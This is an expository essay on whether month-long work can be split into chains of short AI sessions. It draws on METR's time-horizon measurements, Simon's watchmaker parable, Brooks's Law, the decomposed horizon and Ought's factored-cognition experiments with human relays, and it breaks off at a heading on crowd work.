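# Whether Long Tasks Reduce to Chains of Short Tasks

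## The claim that long tasks are chains of short ones

AI researchers commonly describe how capable a system is by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Suppose a software project would take one engineer a month, about 167 working hours, and an AI can reliably do one-hour programming jobs. Someone could split the project into a couple of hundred such jobs, give them to the AI one after another, and combine the results. According to the reduction claim, the AI can therefore do the project, because competence at short tasks, together with splitting, supporting software or human checks, is enough for competence at long ones. People who doubt the claim suspect that a month of work involves something that separate one-hour jobs can't supply, such as the engineer's growing understanding of why the program is designed the way it is.

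The doubt is based on how language models run. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A session is one run of the model, starting from an empty context window, and whatever the model worked out in one session is lost in the next unless something outside the model saved it. The scaffold does this saving. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes, starts new sessions and routes work. If each one-hour job gets its own session, the AI that writes the ninetieth piece has only the files to work from, like a contractor who joined the project that morning.

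### AGI on a scale of time

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, as a matter of degree, measured by time. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would beat experts at answering quick trivia questions, recognizing objects in a picture or telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-minute AGI would also beat them at looking up facts, justifying an opinion and answering questions about a short text. A 1-month AGI would also beat them at writing a new operating system, becoming proficient in an unfamiliar field and making scientific discoveries.

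The time limit t applies only to the humans. Ngo set aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, expecting that the bottleneck would usually be whether a system can do a task at all. If the result is good enough, a system qualifies as a 1-month AGI whether it works through hundreds of one-hour sessions or straight through. The definition is therefore neutral on whether long tasks reduce to short ones.

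Ngo also extended the scale to groups, defining a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. On this scale, superintelligence is something like a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The second number would be redundant if every task divided into pieces that people could do in parallel, because only the product of t and n would matter. Thirty people with a day would then match one person with thirty days. Experience with adding staff to late projects suggests that not every task divides this way.

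Ngo's main reason for indexing by time is that staying coherent over a long stretch is hard. Humans still struggle with it, although evolution presumably selected for it strongly. For language models, longer episodes also stray further from the situations in their training data. Training directly on long tasks takes more computation and calendar time per attempt, so developers end up with less data. Ngo offered these points as intuitions and left the value of the framework to be settled empirically. If they are right, a chain of short sessions looks attractive, because no single session has to stay coherent for long. It is less clear whether chaining removes the difficulty or only moves it into whatever joins the sessions together.

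### METR's time horizon

Nobody can test an AI on "most cognitive tasks", so there is no procedure for measuring t-AGI. The closest measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. (For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead.) It then combines a model with a scaffold and has the resulting agent try every task six times. Finally it fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length.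 One can write such a curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve, at h divided by 4^(1/b). With b = 1, for instance, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10.

The result measures difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can run on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do. An agent also doesn't succeed at every task below its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The AI in the opening example,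 which does one-hour jobs *reliably*, must therefore have a 50% horizon well above one hour. Establishing that reliability would be difficult. A main author on the original METR study estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a low-context worker, someone who joins a project knowing only what others have written down. An engineer who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. The tasks are also mostly technical, with success criteria that a program can check. The same METR author reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. A system with a one-week horizon would therefore still fall well short of a 1-week AGI, which would have to do most kinds of cognitive work better than most experts could in a week.

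The detail most relevant to the reduction claim is that METR counts something as a long task only if it is a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This definition still allows for the possibility that long tasks could be split in cleverer ways. The agents also have scaffolds during the test, so the measured horizon already includes any help the scaffolds give with notes and planning.

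### Current horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled around every seven months over the preceding six years. Growth has since been faster. In December 2025, METR measured the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the record would be 24 hours at the end of 2026.

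That forecast was too low. In November, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the longest horizons are now about a work week, for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate, and METR published the two results eleven months apart, although on different sets of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment, on which models fared worse.

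The rate of growth seems solid, but the level, such as "a work week", seems much less so. Before the update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to time. The suite that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks over eight hours, and METR had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

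Others think the chart misleads about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs inside the two companies. Extrapolating METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the in-house horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is reconstructed from a different benchmark index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A large gap is still believable, because METR has itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when grading is holistic instead of automatic. If the gap is anywhere near as large as Naam believes, an AI with a one-week horizon on clean tasks could still need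 a lot of splitting and supervision to get through a week of office work.

### Three strengths of the reduction claim

In its strongest form, the reduction claim holds that every long task splits into pieces of about a minute, each done by one worker or in one session. If this is right, a system that is good at one-minute work already has all the competence a month-long project requires, and only cost and organization remain. The one-hour AI would then have more than enough competence for the engineer's project.

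A more moderate form of the claim is that tasks split only down to some larger piece, which might take an hour for one project and several weeks for another. The important quantity is then the size of the largest piece that can't be split further. The decomposed horizon defines this precisely as the shortest stint T such that a relay of workers, each with only T, could complete the task. Ngo seems to hold this moderate view, writing that a 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because even projects that take people much longer, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always break down into subtasks that don't need the full context. This allows pieces of up to a year, so one can accept it while doubting that tasks also split into pieces that take only hours.

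The weakest form of the claim is that some kinds of task can be split into short ones. Searching ten million words for a few sentences splits perfectly, while METR's debugging example seems much less likely to split. On this view, the question about the month-long project has no general answer. Translating two hundred independent modules into a new programming language might be done without trouble as a chain of short tasks, and redesigning a badly tangled system might not, although both take an engineer a month.

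For these claims, planning and integration count as pieces. If an expert needs two days to work out how to divide the project, the project contains a two-day piece, however short the resulting jobs are. Without this rule, the claims would be too easy to satisfy, because a person could do all the hard thinking while dividing the project and the AI would get credit for the rest.

The time-horizon data may slightly favor one of the three. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere it rose steadily, so difficulty increases much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30. The flat stretch is what one would expect if half-hour tasks were, for an AI, little more than strings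 of two-minute ones, and the climb after it suggests that longer tasks are not simply more of the same. But the longer tasks may be harder for reasons other than length, such as needing rarer knowledge, in which case the curve would not be evidence about whether long tasks split into short ones.

### What joins the pieces

Whether a long task reduces to short ones also depends on who or what joins them. The simplest option is a fixed program, whose programmer decides the steps in advance. For example, the program might split a long document into chapters, start a session to summarize each one, and then start another to merge the summaries. Such a program does not plan as it runs, so it suits tasks that can be divided up beforehand, unlike a month of debugging.

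A managing model can read what the other sessions produce, pick the next piece of work as it goes, and change the plan when a piece fails. But the managing model also has a limited context window, and working out what should happen in week three may be the hardest piece of the project. If the model is competent only at one-hour work, it has to manage the project in one-hour pieces too.

A person can remember the whole project and knows what the client wants, but a person's involvement makes success weaker evidence of what the AI can do alone. An engineer who finishes a month's project in one week by directing AI sessions has saved a lot of time, but has not shown that the AI could have done the project without help. METR's measurements do not settle whether a long horizon should refer to work done with or without a person's help. Its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, and the METR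 author quoted above sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project independently or only with a manager's usual feedback.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would grow from one week to one working month in about two doublings, or seven to eight months. If long tasks are chains of short ones, a well-built chain could deliver month-long projects sooner. Otherwise, the horizon measured on self-contained tasks may reach a month well before AI can do the month-long work that people actually have.

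A chain of short tasks can fail at several places, roughly in this order:

- splitting the task so that no piece is too large for the worker who gets it, including when the workers are people with only a few minutes each;
- keeping errors in one piece from spoiling the pieces that follow;
- passing work between sessions and agents without losing what the next one needs;
- holding a large software project together, where all of these difficulties meet;
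- supplying the understanding that a person builds up over months on a problem;
- bringing in people to plan, check and repair between steps, at a cost in human time that may cancel the gain.

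## Splitting a task and the largest piece that cannot be split

Suppose two people build an online shop, one writing the checkout page and the other the inventory panel. They can work separately for days if the checkout needs only one thing from the inventory, such as the number of each item in stock. They have to agree on an interface, meaning the form in which the checkout receives that number, and keep it fixed. If the interface keeps changing, each of them has to keep reading the other's code. Each also needs a written description of what to build. A client who would recognize a good checkout page but can't describe one in advance can't yet hand that work to a stranger.

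### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has one temperature.

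Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large values of r_ij all fall in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε. In a system with such a matrix, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate, so once temperatures have evened out within each room, we can describe the whole building with one temperature reading per room.

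In a divided project, the interface serves the same purpose as the thermometer. The person writing the checkout doesn't need to know what happened in the inventory code today, only the stock count it produces. But weak links between pieces still matter in the long run. Two pieces that are independent enough for a day's work may no longer fit together after a month, so even a well-structured project needs some work to reconcile them.

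Simon concedes that almost no conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he argues that the property is common among systems that actually exist. One exception he mentions is household consumption, which has strong ties to nearly every industry, while most industries trade heavily with only a few others. Many programs contain something similar, such as a data format that every module reads, and a change to it can affect every module at once.

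### The two watchmakers

To explain why such structures are common, Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls often interrupt them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, Hora loses only the subassembly he is working on.

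Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds a part, and let E(k) be the average number of steps it takes to finish an assembly of k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the other k − 1 parts have to be in place. This gives

E(k) = (1 + E(k − 1)) / (1 − p), with E(0) = 0,

which works out to

E(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p.

At p = 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per assembly and 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,174 steps. Hora is therefore nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon had put the ratio at 4,000. Saltzer (1996) gives the corrected calculation in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at MIT. Simon's method in effect counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, the average loss when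 the phone rings, although nine in ten attempts succeed and take ten steps.

The formula also gives the result for quieter workshops:

| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus, steps per watch | Hora, steps per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |

In the last row Tempus does better, because the phone rarely rings and Hora spends 110 extra steps joining subassemblies. If an interruption stands for an AI session running out of room or going wrong, splitting helps when sessions fail often relative to the length of the job. As models become reliable over longer stretches, splitting helps less, but joining the pieces still takes extra work.

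The parable leaves out two difficulties of dividing a task. Hora's subassemblies stay finished, whereas a programmer often has to reopen a completed module when a later one exposes a wrong assumption. Hora also starts with a design that divides into tens, and Simon's arithmetic omits the time it took to find that design. Saltzer notes that Simon offers no arguments against hierarchy. One would be that the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones.

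### Why longer projects may split better

Cotra argued in March 2026 that longer tasks are usually easier to split. Her example of a one-hour task is debugging one failing test. Having one person add a print statement, another read the error message and a third change the faulty line would go badly, because each step depends on everything before it and on the exact state of the code. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they depend on each other. The game logic, for example, depends on how the graphics work. One programmer would probably finish soonest by doing it all in a day.

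On a month-long project, a document explaining how the pieces fit together starts to help even someone working alone, and several people working in parallel can finish sooner than one. Projects of several person-years nearly always have milestones and a team.

Cotra concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be an exception. But most large software projects look to Cotra like bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as a 100-question arithmetic test is a bundle of 30-second tasks. In the extreme version of this view, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project.

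The argument rests on experience of how people organize software work, which seems only moderately good evidence about AI sessions. Engineers who take separate parts of a month-long project attend the same meetings, ask each other questions and remember last week's work. A project that can be split among them may therefore not be splittable among low-context workers.

A selection effect like the one in Simon's parable also applies here. An organization can finish a project of a hundred person-years only if the project can be divided among many people, so the very long projects we see are probably the ones that split well. Tasks that would take one person twenty years may be rare in offices mainly because almost nobody would pay for them.

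### The decomposed horizon

An arithmetic test with enough questions could take as many hours as the mathematician's conjecture, so total hours can't distinguish them. The decomposed horizon, the shortest stint with which a relay of workers could still finish the task, can. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested this measure in April 2026, allowing an unlimited supply of workers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, added a cap on total labor of about 100 times what the task would normally take. One can write the capped version as

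D = min over splits S of (max over pieces i in S of t_i), subject to Σ t_i ≤ 100 × H,

where t_i is the time a person needs for piece i and H is the time one expert would need for the whole task. Each way of splitting the task has a longest piece, and D is the shortest that this longest piece can be. As before, planning and integration count as pieces.

Suppose a project takes 160 hours, and 32 of them go into design decisions so interdependent that one person has to make them together. The other 128 hours split cleanly, but whether they are split into sixteen eight-hour pieces or 128 one-hour pieces, D is still 32 hours, and the project still needs a worker who can handle a 32-hour task. An AI that is reliable only on tasks of up to eight hours could do 80% of the project, measured in hours, and still be unable to deliver it.

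Only a better way of dividing the design work would lower D. Perhaps someone could spend 20 hours defining interfaces that let four people make the decisions separately, in 12 hours each. The longest piece would then take 20 hours. Total labor would rise from 160 hours to 196, still far below the cap.

The time t_i includes reading whatever earlier workers left behind. If a newcomer needs 50 minutes to catch up, a one-hour stint yields ten minutes of new work, and the project takes six times as much labor. Under the cap, at least 1% of all the hours, or an average of 36 seconds per hour, must be work that the lone expert would also have done. Very short stints fail this condition on any project that takes long to understand.

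Another of Simon's examples shows why the cap is needed. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 10^20 combinations. Suppose a locksmith could drill it open in eight hours. Without a cap, the decomposed horizon would be a few seconds, because enough people could each try one combination. With a cap of 800 hours, they could try only a few hundred thousand combinations and would have almost no chance of opening the safe.

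Now suppose the safe is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. A person can then set the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries in total, or ten strangers could take a dial each. The combination hasn't changed, but the task is now separable because each dial can be checked without the others.

Christiano expected many easily checked tasks to have decomposed horizons far below their total length for this reason. If someone wants to rebuild an existing program and has tests for it, a newcomer can pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves, and make the test pass without breaking the rest. Like the clicks, the tests show whether a step worked. Christiano expected a huge team working this way to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and to write hard-to-maintain code. For the very large software projects that AI agents had completed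 by then, he guessed a decomposed horizon of a few days or a week, and Greenblatt found that reasonably likely.

Joining tasks together makes them longer but hardly raises the decomposed horizon. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark in which some long tasks combine several independent ones into a single workflow. The workflow can be any length, but its longest piece is still about as long as its longest component. Combining the tasks adds coordination steps for switching between them, checking them against each other and tracking progress.

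Weak evidence from ordinary occupations fits the idea that one hard piece can determine whether an agent can take over a whole task. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) used AI models to rate how fully an agent could take over each of 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. Tasks that take a human about 12 minutes were the most likely to be rated fully delegable. Very short tasks were often parts of a physical or personal activity. Long ones bundled several steps, and a single step that needed a person was enough to rule out full delegation. But the models also estimated how long each task takes, so the finding rests on model estimates and not on attempts to delegate the tasks.

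A one-week decomposed horizon would be a larger achievement for an AI than an ordinary one-week time horizon. Greenblatt pointed out that it would bring many much longer projects within reach, provided someone pays for the extra labor. He also doubted that a relay of people is quite the right comparison. AI models already seem extremely good, compared with people, at understanding a complicated situation from a clear written description, so they may lose less at each handoff.

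### Planning and coordination

Cotra doubts that the extreme version of the argument will fully work, mostly because of planning. People on a project benefit a lot from a feel for the bigger picture, which lists of assigned jobs don't fully capture. Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this feel to carry it out might itself be a two-month task. If nobody can divide the planning, the project has a decomposed horizon of two months even if every other piece takes an hour. Two months is about 330 working hours, four times what the 80-hour agents could manage.

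Cotra's figure is a guess, but it agrees with a rule of thumb from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. He wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a software schedule should allow one third for planning, one sixth for coding, one quarter for testing components and early versions of the system, and one quarter for testing the whole system. In a month of 167 hours, that is about 56 hours of planning, 28 of coding and 84 of testing. The coding, which looks most like a set of one-hour jobs, is the smallest part. Brooks thought a third was barely enough time to plan a solid specification, and not enough to include research or exploring new techniques.

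Planning can often be split as well. One person might choose the main components in a week and leave the design of each to others, which would cut the longest piece from two months to closer to a week. This works if the first division is sound. If it is one of the plausible but wrong divisions Saltzer describes, people may find out only after they have built several components, and somebody then has to understand enough of the project to divide it again. Cotra also sees an advantage for AI here, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and progress tracking than a human team would tolerate.

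More workers also means more communication. Brooks separates this into training, which every newcomer needs, and coordination among the workers. Training costs grow in proportion to the number of workers. If every part has to be coordinated with every other part, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2,

so four workers have six times as many pairs as two. For 200 one-hour sessions that would be 19,900 pairs. A nearly decomposable project needs far fewer. With twenty groups of ten, in which everyone coordinates within the group and the groups coordinate as wholes, there are 900 pairs inside groups and 190 between them.

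Brooks gives the example of a 12 person-month project, with three people scheduled for four months. The first milestone, due after one month, takes two months. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them, which uses three person-months that were not in the estimate. The work also has to be divided again, into five parts instead of three, so some finished work is wasted. At the end of the third month, well over seven person-months of work remain, with five people and one month to do it. Cases like this are the basis for Brooks's Law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

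An AI session that can read a project's documents in minutes avoids most of the month of training. The rest of Brooks's argument still applies, because dividing the work again wastes finished work, and pieces that depend heavily on each other need coordinating whoever does them.

### Team time and solo time

In the same post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports a METR colleague's conjecture that the calendar time a large team needs for a task may measure its intrinsic difficulty better than the time one person would need alone. Cotra says the two times had been very similar for the tasks in METR's suite, which then ranged from one second to perhaps 20 hours. They could diverge quickly for longer tasks.

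Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs 50 hours for projects that take one person 160 hours, and 200 hours for projects that take one person 2,000. An AI that moves from the first kind of project to the second doubles its horizon twice in team time, but more than three and a half times in solo time, which is what METR measures. If the conjecture is right, steady progress in what agents can do would appear on METR's chart as faster than exponential growth, which would affect any date forecast from the chart. Growth has sped up since Cotra wrote, but faster improvement of the models would produce the same pattern, so the acceleration is at best weak support for the conjecture.

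METR's tasks were also poorly suited to testing it. METR (2026) noted in January that all of them were self-contained, while most months-long tasks people do require collaboration. To compare the two measures properly, someone would have to pay teams and individuals to do the same long projects.

Team time and the decomposed horizon can differ greatly. Brooks used pregnancy as an example of a job that more workers can't speed up, since it takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought much of debugging was similar because each step has to wait for the one before. If a task is a chain of a hundred one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one, any team will need at least 100 hours to finish it. But if a few lines of notes are enough to pass on each result, the task's decomposed horizon is only about an hour.

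Team time can therefore make a task look harder than it is for a relay of AI sessions, which can run one after another. But it does give an upper limit on the decomposed horizon, because if a team of newcomers can finish within 100 hours of calendar time and under the labor cap, nobody on it has worked longer than 100 hours.

### When more sessions don't add up

A relay is useful only if later sessions build on what earlier ones did. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a kind of work where this soon stops happening. Their model compares improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. An agent can reach only a share λ of the apples, while a human can reach all of them. Let x_H be the money spent on people and x_A the money spent on agents, and let r_H and r_A measure how quickly each of them finds apples. Then

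apples remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H).

With no human effort, the second term stays at 1 − λ. If agents can reach 60% of the apples, 40% remain on the tree no matter how many times someone runs the agents. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth between a week and a month of professional labor, but that running an agent twice would not double that amount.

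Part of their evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors developed a new optimizer, Muon, which cut the training time by 21%. Two patches from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, by replacing slow loops with library calls and by merging two operations.

In the model, each apple has a fixed height. This rules out by assumption that several short runs could together reach something none of them could reach alone, which is what defenders of the reduction claim hope for. Cunningham and Shetty note that the model is too simple in one way, because human discoveries open up new ones for agents. They also expect each new generation of models to reach higher. The contest results are consistent with a fixed height, but two patches from early 2026 are weak evidence for a general limit.

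## Experiments with people who each work for a few minutes

Researchers can use people instead of AI to test whether many short stints of work can achieve something that no single stint could. Each person gets a few minutes on a problem and relies only on what earlier workers wrote down. The nonprofit Ought ran several such experiments between 2018 and 2020. Researchers who study crowd work, in which strangers do small paid jobs online, had already been splitting up tasks for years.

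### Copies of one person

In January 2016 Paul Christiano described a thought experiment called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Ought worked with a version in which each copy works for only a short time, such as 15 minutes.

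One of Ought's practice questions was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. With invented figures, HCH might answer it like this:

1. Hugh can't count the cells, so he decides to divide the frog's volume by the volume of one cell. He asks the machine for both.
2. One copy of Hugh sees only the question about the frog's volume, and doesn't know why anyone wants it. He asks two more copies for the frog's length and its proportions.
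3. They reply that it is 8 mm long and that its length, width and height are roughly in the ratio 8:3:2. The copy treats the frog as a box and answers 48 cubic millimeters.
4. Another copy treats a cell as a cube 0.02 mm wide and answers 0.000008 cubic millimeters.
5. Hugh divides the first answer by the second and gets six million cells.

To define this more exactly, let A_0(q) be Hugh's answer to question q without help, and let A_n(q) be his answer when he can put questions to A_(n−1). HCH is what this approaches as n grows. If every copy asks b questions and the tree is n levels deep, the number of people in it, including Hugh, is

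1 + b + b² + … + b^n = (b^(n+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

With b = 2 and n = 10, there are 2,047 people. If each works for only 15 minutes, together they do about 512 hours of work, which would take one person about three months full-time.

Christiano proposed HCH as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgment, which an AI could learn to imitate. He didn't know whether such a system would be as capable as other AI systems. Ought studied that question under the name factored cognition, asking whether people can solve hard problems by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that make sense without the surrounding context. The idea that they can is close to the strongest form of the reduction claim. Ought's approach also follows the rule that planning counts as a piece, because the people who each work for a few minutes have to do all the splitting themselves.

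In principle, such a tree can run any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express every algorithm (Ought, 2018). He worked through the evaluation of two small expressions as a series of questions and answers, and the software could then evaluate any other expression by reusing the recorded steps. So if a large enough tree fails on a solvable problem, probably nobody in it found the right procedure, or somebody made a mistake in carrying it out.

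### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. The experiment ran from September to November 2018. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Each player had ten minutes, after which a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

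The players started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work. That is 12 hours per solved problem, at least eight times what one person should need. This ratio somewhat understates how well the relay worked, since some unfinished chains had made real progress. On one unsolved problem, the players' answer was off by only a hundred-millionth.

Most problems also got little time. Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven ten-minute turns (70 minutes) per problem. The labor cap in the decomposed horizon would have allowed 100 times the solo time, or 33 to 150 hours per problem. The trial is therefore decent evidence that ten-minute relays among strangers are inefficient, but very weak evidence that they can't eventually succeed.

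The individual chains are more informative than the totals. One player recalls sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing all ten minutes to read it. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that required no understanding of the whole, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain, with 41 players, failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which none of the later players found in their ten minutes.

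Ought gave several reasons for the poor results besides the time limit. New players tried to get as far as they could on the problem, and it usually took them several attempts to learn that it was better to make a small contribution and leave things tidy for the next person. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, so it was hard to tell whether splitting the work was to blame. Players also couldn't tell whether a stranger's code was sound. Ought started relays with regular teams to address these problems, but later dropped the project.

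### Trees of questions

A second set of trials was closer to HCH. Seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organizations met online for seven one-hour sessions, using a web app called Mosaic. They mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions, a participant had about 90 seconds with each question or subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was still confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and total time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write.

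In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers by splitting tasks. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), this was partly because any interesting task required an extremely large tree of subtasks, and partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. Both experts had read the review, but one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six further questions, and a different judge settled each of those in the same way.

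These trees also grew. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win, but many of the strategies worked only for the particular rules and kind of review. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to spend concentrated time on the problem. If that is right, developing the method of splitting was itself a long task, even though the jobs it produced were short.

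### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most careful experiment tested only whether people working briefly could check an argument that someone else had already divided into steps. In the experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

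At least four people judged each step, for a total of 2,722 judgments. For comparison, Ought also showed judges the claim alone, and the claim with quotes but no subclaims.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

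Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The step-by-step judges did better and accepted only one false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. This result probably overstates how well they did, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. Under three other settings it tried, accuracy on the separate steps ranged from 55% to 67%. The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that splitting the argument further helped.

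Many of the errors came from missing context. Let S be a false claim, q a quote that seems to support it, and t the full text of the review. Ought found that many cases looked like this:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

For example, one false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The review seemed to support this by calling them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were adults, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered over a text of up to 5,000 characters and the opposing expert had room for only 200. True claims could fail for a similar reason, since a reviewer might spend two paragraphs conveying that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

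Under one choice of cutoffs, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Someone who sees only a single step of an argument will find a gap much harder to notice than an error. The task also favored splitting, because the experts had read the full text and picked claims that suited small arguments, so the short-term workers didn't have to work out how to divide the task. The researcher Wei Dai commented under Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked whether there had been any later ones.

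### Crowd work

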